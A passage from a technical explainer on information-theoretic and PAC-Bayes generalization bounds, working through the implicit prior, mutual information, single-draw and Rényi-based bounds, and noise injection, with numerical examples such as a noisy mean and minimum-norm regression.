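| Original with A and B swapped | 0.29 | 0.368 | 0.280 | −0.088 | 0.38 |
| Returns whichever has the lower training loss | 0.64 | 0.083 | 0.200 | 0.117 | 0.56 |
| Returns A and stores a copy of the example | 1.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.74 |

The first two algorithms ignore their data and so have no gap, but one has four times the loss of the other. Choosing the setting with the lower training loss uses more information than the original algorithm and has a larger gap, but it does better on new examples because its training loss is much lower. The last row shows that high mutual information need not cause a gap. The stored copy counts towards the mutual information because it is part of the parameters, but the model never uses it to make a prediction.

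Memorisation causes a large gap between training loss and population loss when the model relies on it. Imagine a population of a million equally likely photographs with two equally common labels. An algorithm stores its 10,000 training photographs in order, with their labels, and guesses at random on any other photograph. Its training loss is 0 and its population loss is about 0.495, since it has seen about 1% of the population. Its mutual information is 10,000 × ln(1,000,000), or about 138,000 nats, which makes the bound 2.6 and therefore vacuous. An algorithm that ignored the data and always guessed would have a population loss of 0.5, so storing the whole training set barely improves on guessing.

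Xu and Raginsky treat reducing mutual information as a trade-off. An algorithm that extracts less information from its training data usually has a smaller generalization gap but fits that data less well.

### The log ratio for a single run

Mutual information is an average over all possible runs. For one run, which has one training set and one Φ, the corresponding quantity is

ln( p(Φ|Train) / p(Φ) ).

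Hellström and Durisi (2020) call this log ratio the information density in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*. By Bayes' rule, it also equals ln( p(Train|Φ) / Popᴺ(Train) ), so it measures both how much the training set raised the probability of these parameters and how much these parameters raise the probability of the training set.

If the algorithm returns B after example 3, the log ratio is ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 nats. If it returns A, the log ratio is ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 nats, because A is one-sixth as likely after example 3 as it is on average. The earlier KL divergence of 0.551 nats for example 3 is the weighted average of these two values.

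A single run can have a negative log ratio, but rarely one far below zero. The average of p(Φ)/p(Φ|Train) over actual runs is at most 1, so the probability of a log ratio of −c or lower is at most e⁻ᶜ. For example, a log ratio of −5 nats or lower has a probability of at most about 0.7%.

Xu and Raginsky's bound limits the average gap over all runs, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits the average over runs on one training set. Hellström and Durisi distinguish both from a single-draw bound, which applies to the one model that the user actually has. There the log ratio takes the place of the KL divergence. In the form that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give for losses between 0 and 1, the gap of that model is at most

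√( (log ratio + ln(ξ/δ)) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ξ is no more than 2 + √(2N). With 10,000 examples, a log ratio of 500 nats and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.16. The extra term ln(ξ/δ) is only about 8 nats, so almost all of the limit comes from the log ratio.

For algorithms that sample from a Gibbs posterior, averages of the log ratio give the expected gap exactly. The output density is proportional to π(Φ) exp(−γ L̂(Φ, Train)), where π is a fixed prior and γ sets how strongly the training loss counts. The log ratio is therefore −γ L̂(Φ, Train) plus terms that depend on Φ alone or on Train alone. When we subtract the log ratio's average under independent Φ and Train from its average over actual runs, these extra terms cancel, because Φ and Train each have the same distribution in both averages. By the gap identity, the remainder is γ times the expected gap.

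The first of these averages is the mutual information. The second is minus the average KL divergence in the other direction, from the implicit prior to the output density. The expected gap is therefore the sum of the mutual information and this average divergence, all divided by γ. Hellström and colleagues credit this result to Aminian and colleagues. The expected gap can't be negative, so no Gibbs posterior behaves like the perverse algorithm.

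With γ = 10 and equal prior weight on A and B, the Gibbs posterior returns A with probability 0.993, 0.989 and 0.378 on the three examples. The divergences are 0.264 and 0.452 nats, and dividing their sum by γ gives an expected gap of 0.0716. Xu and Raginsky's bound limits the gap to 0.36.

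## Why is it the best prior for a generalisation guarantee?

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every prior that doesn't depend on the training set, so we can choose the prior that makes the bound lowest. In the bound on McAllester's slides, the prior affects only the KL divergence, not the training loss or ln(1/δ). The best prior is therefore the implicit prior, because it minimises the KL divergence from the output density to the prior, averaged over training sets.

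### The two parts of the cost

Let π(Φ) be any prior that doesn't depend on the training set. For one training set and one Φ, we can split the log ratio inside the KL divergence by inserting the implicit prior:

ln( p(Φ|Train)/π(Φ) ) = ln( p(Φ|Train)/p(Φ) ) + ln( p(Φ)/π(Φ) )

Now average both sides over runs of the algorithm, with Train drawn from the population and Φ from p(Φ|Train). The left side becomes the expected KL divergence from the output density to π. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information. The second term doesn't contain Train, so its average depends only on how often each Φ comes out of the algorithm overall, which is what the implicit prior describes. That average is KL(p, π), and so

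E[ KL(p(Φ|Train), π) ] = I(Φ;Train) + KL(p, π).

The mutual information is the same for every π. The other term, KL(p, π), is never negative, and it is zero only if π is the implicit prior p. Any other prior therefore increases the average KL divergence by exactly KL(p, π). The proof makes no assumptions about the loss or how the algorithm works, but it needs the mutual information to be finite, since otherwise the average divergence is infinite for every prior.

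In the population of three examples, the implicit prior gives setting A a probability of 0.6. The table compares it with two other priors.

| Prior probability of A | KL after example 1 | KL after example 2 | KL after example 3 | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.3096 |
| 0.6 (implicit prior) | 0.226 | 0.092 | 0.551 | 0.2895 |
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 0 | 1.146 | 0.3941 |

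Averaged over training sets, the KL divergence from the output density to the prior is 0.0201 nats larger for the uniform prior than for the implicit prior. This difference equals the KL divergence from the implicit prior, (0.6, 0.4), to the uniform prior, (0.5, 0.5). The implicit prior gives the smallest average divergence, but another prior can give a smaller one for a particular training set. After training on example 3, for instance, the divergence is 0.368 nats with the uniform prior and 0.551 with the implicit prior. Using the output density itself as the prior would reduce the divergence to zero, but the theorem doesn't allow this because the output density depends on the training set.

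In McAllester's bound, using π instead of the implicit prior raises the expected bound by (50/9) × Lmax × KL(p, π)/N. Dziugaite and colleagues prove that the implicit prior is optimal for a family of such linear bounds, indexed by a number β between 0 and 1. McAllester's constants correspond to β = 0.9. The same prior is optimal for every value of β and of the confidence parameter δ. It is optimal among priors that use none of the training data. A prior computed from part of the data can sometimes do better, if the bound's training loss excludes that part.

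A prior can differ from the optimum without loosening the bound much. If an equal mixture of a thousand candidate priors includes the implicit prior, its expected KL divergence is at most ln 1,000 nats above the minimum. Choosing the best candidate after seeing the training set carries the same penalty. With 10,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the extra ln 1,000 nats add less than 0.004 to the bound. But if a prior gives zero probability to parameters the algorithm sometimes returns, the expected divergence is infinite.

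The result also means that the prior in a guarantee can differ from any prior the algorithm uses. The Bayesian who estimated a coin's chance of heads started from a uniform prior. After a thousand flips of the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, her posterior is on average about 2.8 nats from that uniform prior, but only about 0.35 nats from her implicit prior. She can keep learning with the uniform prior and, if she knew the population, could state her guarantee with the implicit one. The reduction hardly matters for one parameter, but it grows with the number of parameters.

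### From a confidence budget to mutual information

In *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, Langford and Blum reached the implicit prior by asking how to divide a tolerated probability of failure. Dziugaite and colleagues credit the 2003 version of this paper as the first to choose a prior by minimising the expected bound.

In their setting the algorithm returns one hypothesis h from a list. The user gives each hypothesis a share μ(h) of the failure probability δ, with the shares adding up to 1. A hypothesis whose true error rate is above ε gets all N training examples right with probability at most e^(−εN). Setting this equal to δμ(h) gives each hypothesis its own limit:

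ε(h) = (1/N)( ln(1/δ) + ln(1/μ(h)) )

The probability that at least one hypothesis with no training mistakes has a true error above its limit is then at most δ. A larger share of δ gives a hypothesis a tighter limit, so it makes sense to give larger shares to the hypotheses that the algorithm is likely to return. The expected limit is lowest when μ(h) is the implicit prior, which is the probability that the algorithm returns h, over the draw of the examples and the algorithm's own randomness.

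Langford and Blum could not compute it, so they replaced it with an estimate for algorithms that make a series of small choices. Their method splits the budget equally among the options at each step. For example, an algorithm might learn a rule of the form "feature 3 or feature 8 or ..." by adding one feature at a time. If there are 1,000 features and it stops after five, the penalty for its rule is at most about 35 nats. Splitting the budget equally among all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules would make the penalty 693 nats.

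They also found that the optimality weakens when the hypothesis makes some training mistakes. The limit on the gap is then the square root of (ln(1/δ) + ln(1/μ(h)))/(2N). The implicit prior minimises the expected square of this limit but not the expected limit itself. They say a case with two hypotheses is enough to show this. Suppose the algorithm returns the first hypothesis with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and δ = 0.05. The best prior probability for the first is then about 0.924 rather than 0.9. The square root grows more slowly at high values, so the occasional large limit counts for less, and the best prior favours the common outcome a little more. This lowers the expected limit by only about 0.05%.

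The same happens in PAC-Bayes bounds that put the KL divergence under a square root. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so putting the expected divergence under the root gives an upper limit on the expected KL term. The implicit prior minimises this upper limit, as Dziugaite and colleagues point out, though another prior may have a slightly lower expected bound.

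Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, stated the identity for general randomised algorithms. He recognised that, under the best prior, the expected KL term equals the mutual information between the sample and the estimated parameter. He also noted that the average output density p is usually no better known than the population, so in practice one has to use a more spread-out prior π, which adds KL(p, π) to that term. His remedy, localisation, uses a prior that gives more weight to parameters with a low population loss.

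According to Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the field missed Catoni's technique and later rediscovered it under the name "mutual information bounds". Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds*, make the connection explicit. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound on an estimator's expected error that holds for any prior π, apply the identity, and set π equal to the average output density p. The term KL(p, π) is then zero, which leaves a mutual information bound. A bound like Xu and Raginsky's can therefore be seen as a PAC-Bayes bound, averaged over training sets, that uses the best prior.

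### Estimating a mean in a thousand dimensions

The choice of prior can determine whether a guarantee is informative. Suppose each example is a point in 1,000 dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate. The algorithm averages N = 10,000 points and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each coordinate.

Given the training set, the output density is a Gaussian centred on the sample mean, with variance 0.0001 per coordinate. The sample mean itself varies around the true mean from one training set to the next, also with variance 1/N = 0.0001. The implicit prior is therefore a Gaussian centred on the true mean with variance 0.0002. For Gaussians like these, the mutual information per coordinate is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances, so

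I(Φ;Train) = 1,000 × ½ ln 2 ≈ 347 nats.

A conventional fixed prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1 per coordinate. In the most favourable case for this prior, where the true mean is also zero, the expected KL divergence is about 4,105 nats. By the identity, the extra 3,759 nats are the divergence from the implicit prior to the fixed one, or about 3.8 nats per coordinate. The fixed prior spreads its probability over a range about 70 times wider than the one in which the learned parameters fall.

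If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the KL and confidence terms together add about 0.19 to the bound with the implicit prior. With the fixed prior they add about 2.28, which makes the bound vacuous even if the training loss is zero. The algorithm, the data and the learned parameters are the same in both cases.

A narrower fixed prior would help only if it were in the right place. The table gives expected divergences for two possible true means.

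| Prior | True mean 0 in every coordinate | True mean 0.1 in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit prior | 347 | 347 |
| Centred on 0, variance 1 | 4,105 | 4,110 |
| Centred on 0, variance 0.0002 | 347 | 25,347 |

In the first column, the narrow prior is the same as the implicit prior. In the second, it is about seven standard deviations away from the true mean in each of a thousand coordinates. Someone who doesn't know the population has to choose a wide prior to be safe. The implicit prior doesn't need to be wide, because it shifts with the population.

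The penalty for using the wide, fixed prior also grows with the amount of data. With a million points and noise of 0.001, the learned parameters fall in a range ten times narrower. The penalty is then 6,408 nats with the fixed prior and still 347 with the implicit prior. In general, the fixed prior's penalty grows like ½ ln N per parameter. Khribch and Alquier remove a logarithmic factor of this kind from bounds for several standard statistical models by approximating the implicit prior with a localised one. For logistic regression with d parameters, an earlier bound with a fixed prior was of order d ln(Nd)/N, and theirs is of order d/N.

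### One training set is not the average

McAllester's slide mistakenly replaces the KL divergence for a single training set with the average, I(Φ;Train). This mistake is easiest to see in the proof of the bound.

Assume that losses lie between 0 and 1, and fix one Φ. The function e^(−0.2ℓ) curves upwards, so between ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1 it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. It is therefore at most 1 − 0.18ℓ. Averaged over a random example, this is at most 1 − 0.18L(Φ), which is at most e^(−0.18L(Φ)). Multiplying over N independent examples gives

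E[ exp( 0.2N( 0.9L(Φ) − L̂(Φ, Train) ) ) ] ≤ 1.

For each training set, let X be the average of this exponential over Φ drawn from the implicit prior. The average of X over training sets is also at most 1. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which led to the mutual information bound on the gap, then gives for every training set

0.2N( 0.9L − L̂ ) ≤ KL(p(Φ|Train), p) + ln X,

with L and L̂ averaged over the output density.

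There are two ways to remove X. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So ln X is at most ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, and rearranging gives the PAC-Bayes bound with this training set's own KL divergence. Alternatively, we can average the whole inequality over training sets. The average of ln X is at most zero by Jensen's inequality, and the average divergence is the mutual information:

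E[L] ≤ (10/9)( E[L̂] + (5/N) I(Φ;Train) )

This version has no ln(1/δ) because it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular training set. Hellström and Durisi derive both kinds of bound from a single exponential inequality. The slide combines the high-probability guarantee of one kind with the mutual information term of the other.

It is possible to have both at a price. The KL divergence is never negative, so Markov's inequality also limits how often it can be far above its average: it exceeds 2I(Φ;Train)/δ with probability at most δ/2. Using the other half of the failure probability for X gives a valid bound,

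L ≤ (10/9)( L̂ + (5Lmax/N)( 2I(Φ;Train)/δ + ln(2/δ) ) ).

The mutual information is now multiplied by 2/δ, which is 40 for δ = 0.05. In the noisy-mean example, this increases the term from 347 nats to about 13,900 and makes the bound vacuous.

The factor of 2/δ is far too pessimistic for the noisy mean. Its KL divergence has a standard deviation of only about 11 nats across training sets and stays below 369 nats 97.5% of the time, so replacing it with its average of 347 would make little difference. Hellström and Durisi show that if the user can bound a higher moment of the KL divergence, the factor shrinks from 2/δ to a root of 2/δ. With the fourth moment, the 13,900 nats fall to about 870, and the generalisation bound is no longer vacuous if the training loss is small.

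### An algorithm that memorises one time in a hundred

The replacement can also fail badly. Suppose there are 22,000 equally likely inputs, all with the correct label 0, and the training set has N = 2,000 examples. The algorithm checks whether the first training input belongs to a particular set of 220 inputs. If it does, which happens with probability 0.01, the algorithm returns a table that gives the label 0 to inputs in the training set and 1 to all others. Otherwise, it returns the rule "always 0", which makes no errors.

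Both outputs have zero training loss. But 2,000 draws cover only about 1,912 distinct inputs, or 8.7% of the total, so the table has a population loss of about 0.91.

The algorithm is deterministic, so the mutual information between its output and the training set is the entropy of its output. The choice between its two branches contributes 0.056 nats. When the algorithm outputs a table, the table contributes about 6,500 nats, because it records which inputs were in the training set. This happens with probability 0.01, so tables contribute about 65 nats on average, and the total is also about 65 nats.

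With δ = 0.005, ln(1/δ) is about 5.3. Putting the mutual information, 65, into the bound gives a limit of (10/9) × (5/2,000) × (65 + 5.3), or about 0.20. To be a valid guarantee, this limit would have to hold for at least 99.5% of training sets, but it fails for 1% of them.

| | 99% of training sets | 1% of training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "Always 0" | Table of inputs seen |
| KL divergence to the implicit prior (nats) | 0.01 | about 6,500 |
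| Population loss | 0 | about 0.91 |
| Correct PAC-Bayes bound | 0.015 | 18 (vacuous) |
| Bound with mutual information instead | 0.20 | 0.20 (false) |

The average of 65 nats describes neither kind of training set. The correct bound is much tighter than 0.20 for the ordinary kind and vacuous for the bad kind, so it rightly gives no guarantee for the table.

*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) proves that the dependence on 1/δ is unavoidable in general. It first shows that if the mutual information is d bits, the probability of a gap larger than ε in either direction is less than (d + 1)/(2Nε² − 1). For the memorising algorithm, d is about 94 bits, so the bound puts the probability of a gap above 0.9 below 2.9%, while the actual probability is 1%.

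They then construct an algorithm that has only a few bits of mutual information and still fails with probability at least 1/N. All inputs again have the same label. Before seeing any data, the algorithm fixes a list of roughly 2ᴺ/N sets, each containing at most half of the inputs. If every training input falls inside one of these sets, it returns a rule that is right on that set and wrong everywhere else. Otherwise it returns the perfect rule. The bad case has a probability between 1/N and 4/N, and its population loss is at least one half. Naming a set from the list takes about N bits, which multiplied by that probability stays at a few bits however large N becomes. For large enough N, a bound that contained only the mutual information and ln(1/δ) would therefore rule out failures that do occur.

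### The best prior for a single trained model

Hellström and Durisi's single-draw bounds use the log ratio for one trained model. The implicit prior again gives the lowest average log ratio, because the average over all runs satisfies the same identity.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) wanted to train neural networks by minimising a single-draw bound, but found that the log ratio varied too much with the random noise in the weights. They replaced it with the Rényi divergence, which averages a power α > 1 of the density ratio and then takes a logarithm. This divergence tends to the KL divergence as α approaches 1. In experiments on three image datasets, their bound was the tightest on average in 20 of 24 settings.

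With this measure the implicit prior is no longer optimal. The lowest cost that any prior can achieve, with the ratio averaged over training sets too, is Sibson's mutual information:

I_α(Φ;Train) = min over π of (1/(α − 1)) ln E[ ( p(Φ|Train)/π(Φ) )^α ],

where Train comes from the population and Φ independently from π. The prior that achieves it has a density proportional to

( E[ p(Φ|Train)^α ] )^(1/α).

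For α = 1 this formula is the plain average, which is the implicit prior. For α = 2 it is the root mean square over training sets, and as α grows it approaches the highest density that any training set gives to Φ. For α > 1, the optimal prior gives more weight than the implicit prior to parameters that are very likely after a few training sets and unlikely after the rest. In the three-example population, the probability of A falls from 0.6 to 0.566 for α = 2, and towards 0.5 as α increases further. B becomes more probable because it is very likely after one example and unlikely after the other two.

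Sibson's mutual information has an advantage over the ordinary kind: it can go into a high-probability bound. Combining a theorem of Viallard and colleagues with the exponential inequality above gives, for losses between 0 and 1,

L(Φ) ≤ (10/9)( L̂(Φ, Train) + (5/N)( I_α(Φ;Train) + (α/(α − 1)) ln(1/δ) ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the single Φ drawn. The information term is the same for every training set, as on McAllester's slide, but there is no factor of 1/δ. The memorising algorithm doesn't contradict this bound, because for α = 2 its Sibson information is more than 6,400 nats rather than 65. Raising the density ratio to a power prevents the frequent good runs from hiding the rare bad ones. As α approaches 1, the factor α/(α − 1) grows without limit, so the formula never yields a bound with the ordinary mutual information and a fixed multiple of ln(1/δ).

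For the noisy mean with α = 2, the optimal prior is still a Gaussian centred on the true mean, but its variance per coordinate is 0.0003 instead of 0.0002. The information term rises from 347 to 549 nats. With δ = 0.05, the information and confidence terms add about 0.31 to the bound for a single draw, compared with 0.19 for the average over draws. Viallard and colleagues note that nobody can compute this bound in practice, because Sibson's information, like the implicit prior, requires averaging over the unknown population.

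## Why must the algorithm's output be a smooth density?

The algorithms in the calculations so far either had finitely many outputs or, as in the noisy-mean example, added noise at the end. When a deterministic algorithm learns real-valued parameters from continuous data, the mutual information between the training set and the parameters is usually infinite. This is why McAllester's version of SGD adds a little noise at the end, which makes the density of its output smooth.

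### A threshold with infinite information

Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 for inputs of at least 0.3 and 0 for the rest. The algorithm receives N = 100 labelled inputs and returns the smallest one with label 1 as its threshold Φ. This threshold classifies every training input correctly. It misclassifies new inputs only between 0.3 and Φ. That interval has an expected length of 1/101, so the population loss is about 0.01.

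For any training set, the output puts all its probability on a single value of Φ. The implicit prior is spread over the values just above 0.3 and gives each value a probability of zero. The ratio inside the KL divergence is therefore infinite for every training set, and so is the mutual information. Both kinds of bound are vacuous, even though the algorithm is right 99% of the time.

*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) attributes the problem to the data. A single point from a continuous distribution contains infinite information because its digits never end. The threshold is an exact copy of one training input, which makes the mutual information infinite but does not harm generalisation. Under the general condition given by Hellström and Durisi, the bound is vacuous if actual runs produce pairs of Φ and Train that would have probability zero if the two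 were independent.

A single-point output is a problem only when the point moves through a continuous range as the training set changes. An algorithm that always returned 0.3 would have zero mutual information between its output and the training set.

Randomness during training doesn't necessarily give the output a density either. A given training set has only finitely many batch orders, so SGD from fixed starting weights can reach only finitely many points. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (2018) lists plain SGD among the algorithms with infinite mutual information, along with SGD that adds noise drawn from the surface of a sphere, which has no volume.

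Real computers store finitely many digits, so the information is finite. Rounded to six decimal places, the threshold has an entropy of about 10.2 nats, and each further digit adds 2.3. This much information per parameter still allows a useful PAC-Bayes bound with one parameter and 100 examples, but not with a large network. A 32-bit parameter can hold 22 nats, and even a network that used 1% of this capacity would need more training examples than parameters to get a useful bound.

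### How much noise to add

If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the threshold after training, the mutual information is at most ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), where v is the variance of the noiseless Φ across training sets, here about 0.0001. The last column of the table is the training loss plus Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap.

| Noise σ | Information, at most (nats) | Training loss | Population loss | Guaranteed limit on population loss |
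|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.010 | none |
| 0.001 | 2.31 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.113 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.085 |

More noise hides more of the training set but makes predictions worse. Of these four settings, σ = 0.01 gives the best guarantee, and it is about as much as the threshold already varies between training sets. Even tiny noise adds 0.005 to the training loss, because half the time it moves the threshold above the training input that determined it.

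The noise a model can tolerate depends on how fast the loss rises around the solution. Near a minimum, noise of variance σ² in one direction raises the loss by about ½cσ², where c is the curvature in that direction. Suppose the learned value in each direction has variance 0.1 across training sets, and we allow noise in that direction to add 0.0005 to the loss. In a sharp direction with c = 100, the noise can have a variance of only 0.00001, so the noisy value carries about 4.6 nats of information about the training set. In a flat direction with c = 0.01, the noise variance can be 0.1, and the noisy value carries only 0.35 nats.

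McAllester's *The Occam Generalization Guarantee* gives a simple version of this trade-off. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same standard deviation σ as the noise, the KL divergence is ‖Φ‖²/(2σ²). For a solution with ‖Φ‖ = 1, this is 5,000 nats when σ = 0.01 and 50 nats when σ = 0.1, so a solution that still predicts well with the larger noise gets a far better guarantee.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied the idea to networks that sort handwritten digits into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9. They started from weights that SGD had learned on 55,000 images, then adjusted the weights, and a separate noise level for each weight, to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats and the bound on the error rate was 16.1%. The noisy network's error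 on test images was about 3.4%, versus 1.8% for the original network. When they trained the same architecture on random labels, the KL divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous, as it should be for a network that can only guess on new images.

### The guarantee belongs to the noisy model

Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% bound applies to a network that adds fresh random noise to its weights at every prediction, not to the network that SGD produced. If the loss were convex in the weights, the bound would also hold without the noise, because by Jensen's inequality zero-mean noise cannot lower the average population loss. But these bounds require a loss with a maximum, and capping a convex loss makes it non-convex.

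*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) uses noise only as a device in the proof, and the algorithm itself never adds it. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, write the step back to the original model as

gap of original ≤ gap of noisy model + change in population loss + change in training loss,

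with both changes taken as average absolute values. For the threshold with σ = 0.01, the terms on the right are at most 0.042, 0.008 and 0.011. The original algorithm therefore has an expected gap of at most about 0.06; its actual gap is 0.01. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) allows any substitute algorithm, not just one with Gaussian noise. It looks for the one with the least information among those whose expected gap falls short of the original's by at most a chosen tolerance.

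Haghifam and colleagues also construct a problem for which no amount of Gaussian noise works. Each input is a list of coin flips, recorded as zeros and ones, that is long enough for some coordinates to be 0 in every training example. With ten examples, the list would have 153,600 coordinates, about 150 of them always 0. Gradient descent moves the weights on those coordinates further from zero than the others, so the coordinates can be identified from the final weights. Noise strong enough to hide this pattern raises the loss substantially because it is added to so many coordinates. As N grows, the true gap shrinks like 1/√N, but the best bound over all noise levels stays above a fixed constant. The loss is convex, so the failure doesn't depend on the complicated loss surface of a neural network.

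Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, avoid this limit by letting the perturbation depend on the training data and the training run, so that they can concentrate it in flat directions. For an 18-layer image classifier, their bound was only a few per cent above the true generalization gap. An earlier bound, which used equal noise in every direction, rose as the batch size decreased, even though the true gap fell.

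However, Peng and colleagues report that almost all of their bound comes from the change in loss and very little from the information term. Haghifam and colleagues had warned that if the changes in loss keep their signs, a large enough perturbation reduces the inequality to a statement that the gap equals itself. Peng and colleagues keep the signs, so their tight bound is weak evidence that the trained weights contain little information.

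### Minimum-norm regression

Linear regression with more parameters than training examples is one of the few cases where we can work out the implicit prior exactly. Suppose the model predicts Φ·x, where Φ has d = 1,000 parameters. There are N = 100 training inputs, each with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and each label is exactly w*·x for some true w* of length 1. With 1,000 unknowns and 100 equations, infinitely many Φ fit the data perfectly.

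Gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Every gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so Φ never leaves the 100-dimensional subspace that they span. The only perfect fit in that subspace is the projection of w* onto it. Any other perfect fit is longer, because it equals this projection plus a nonzero vector perpendicular to the subspace. McAllester uses this result as his first example of implicit regularisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the solution with an L2 penalty approaches this same fit as the penalty's strength shrinks to zero.

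Because Φ is a projection of w*, it is perpendicular to the remainder w* − Φ. The points 0, Φ and w* therefore form a right angle at Φ, so Φ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to w*. Before we add noise, the whole implicit prior lies on this sphere. Each training set gives a single point on it, so the mutual information between the training set and the learned parameters is infinite.

The subspace has no preferred direction and fills 100 of 1,000 dimensions, so the projection of w* averages 0.1w*, which is the mean of the implicit prior. The expected squared length of Φ is also 0.1. About 0.01 of this comes from the part of Φ along w*, and 0.09 from the part perpendicular to it.

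The solution predicts poorly, with an expected squared error of 0.9 on a new example, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) separates the error along w* from the error perpendicular to it. Here Φ falls 0.9 short of w* in the direction of w*, which contributes 0.81, and the perpendicular part contributes 0.09. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that the shortfall occurs because the span of the training inputs covers less of the space containing w* as d grows.

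Now add noise with σ = 0.01 to every parameter and compare the output density with a Gaussian prior that has centre m and the same variance in every direction. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) gives the KL divergence between two such Gaussians. With the best choice of variance, its expected value is

(d/2) ln( 1 + E‖Φ − m‖²/(dσ²) ),

where Φ is the solution before noise. The table gives this cost for two choices of centre and several training set sizes. Its last column applies Xu and Raginsky's bound to the lower cost, for a loss capped at 1.

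| N | Mean of the implicit prior | Cost with centre 0 (nats) | Cost with centre at the mean (nats) | Limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1w* | 347 | 321 | 1.27 (vacuous) |
| 500 | 0.5w* | 896 | 626 | 0.79 |
| 900 | 0.9w* | 1,151 | 321 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | w* | 1,199 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 examples, knowing the direction of w* saves only 26 nats, because most of the variation in Φ is perpendicular to w* and depends on which subspace the training inputs span. The exact implicit prior would save less than one nat more. Centring the prior on w* would require 1,151 nats, because the algorithm never gets close to w* with so few examples.

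With 900 examples, the direction saves much more, 830 nats. With 1,000, the algorithm recovers w* from almost every training set. The output and the implicit prior are then the same single point, so the information is zero even without noise.

Adding more noise doesn't help when N = 100. Noise of 0.01 per parameter already raises the expected squared error from 0.9 to 1.0, which is no better than always predicting zero. Limiting the gap to 0.1 would require cutting the information to 2 nats. That takes noise of about 0.15 per parameter, which adds 22 to the squared error.

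Random starting weights can't replace the added noise either. Gradient descent doesn't change the part of the starting weights outside the span, so the output spreads over the other 900 dimensions. But every output still satisfies the same 100 equations exactly. The set of these solutions has no volume in 1,000 dimensions, and the mutual information remains infinite.

### Symmetry and the random seed

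Neural networks can represent the same function with many different parameters. Swapping two hidden units (the intermediate values a network computes) in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction the same, so a layer with h hidden units has h! equivalent arrangements. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) shows that if the starting weights in each layer are independent and identically distributed, training is equally likely to reach any of these rearranged copies. The output density and the implicit prior both divide their probability equally among the copies, so the symmetry adds nothing to the divergence between them.

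Symmetry can add a lot to the KL divergence between a density around one trained network and a symmetric prior. Dziugaite and Roy show that accounting for a finite set of symmetries can reduce the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. For a layer of 600 units, that is ln(600!), or about 3,242 nats. They found no practical way to average over so many permuted copies of the network. Instead, they centred their prior on the random starting weights, expecting the trained network to keep much of its initial arrangement. This gave much better bounds than a prior centred on zero.

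Their prior depends on the random seed, the number from which a program generates its starting weights and batch order. The theorem allows this because the seed is independent of the training set. But fixing the seed can increase the information:

I(Φ;Train|seed) ≥ I(Φ;Train)

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) derives this in two steps. First, Φ and the seed together contain at least as much information about the training set as Φ alone. Second, the seed alone contains no information about the training set, so the pair's information about it is exactly what Φ provides once the seed is known.

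We can give the algorithm in the three-example population a seed u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It returns A if u is below a threshold of 0.9 for example 1, 0.8 for example 2 or 0.1 for example 3. For u between 0.1 and 0.9, the output separates one example from the other two, which gives 0.637 nats. For any other u, the output is the same for all three examples. The output therefore carries an average of 0.8 × 0.637 = 0.51 nats about the example when the seed is known, compared with 0.29 when it is unknown.

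The increase can be infinite if the seed also determines the noise added at the end, because anyone who knows the seed can then subtract the noise and recover the original parameters exactly. So if the prior depends on the seed, the final noise must come from a separate random source.

### Information in parameters and in functions

The loss depends only on the function f that the parameters compute. Since f is determined by Φ, it can't contain more information about the training set than Φ does:

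I(f;Train) ≤ I(Φ;Train)

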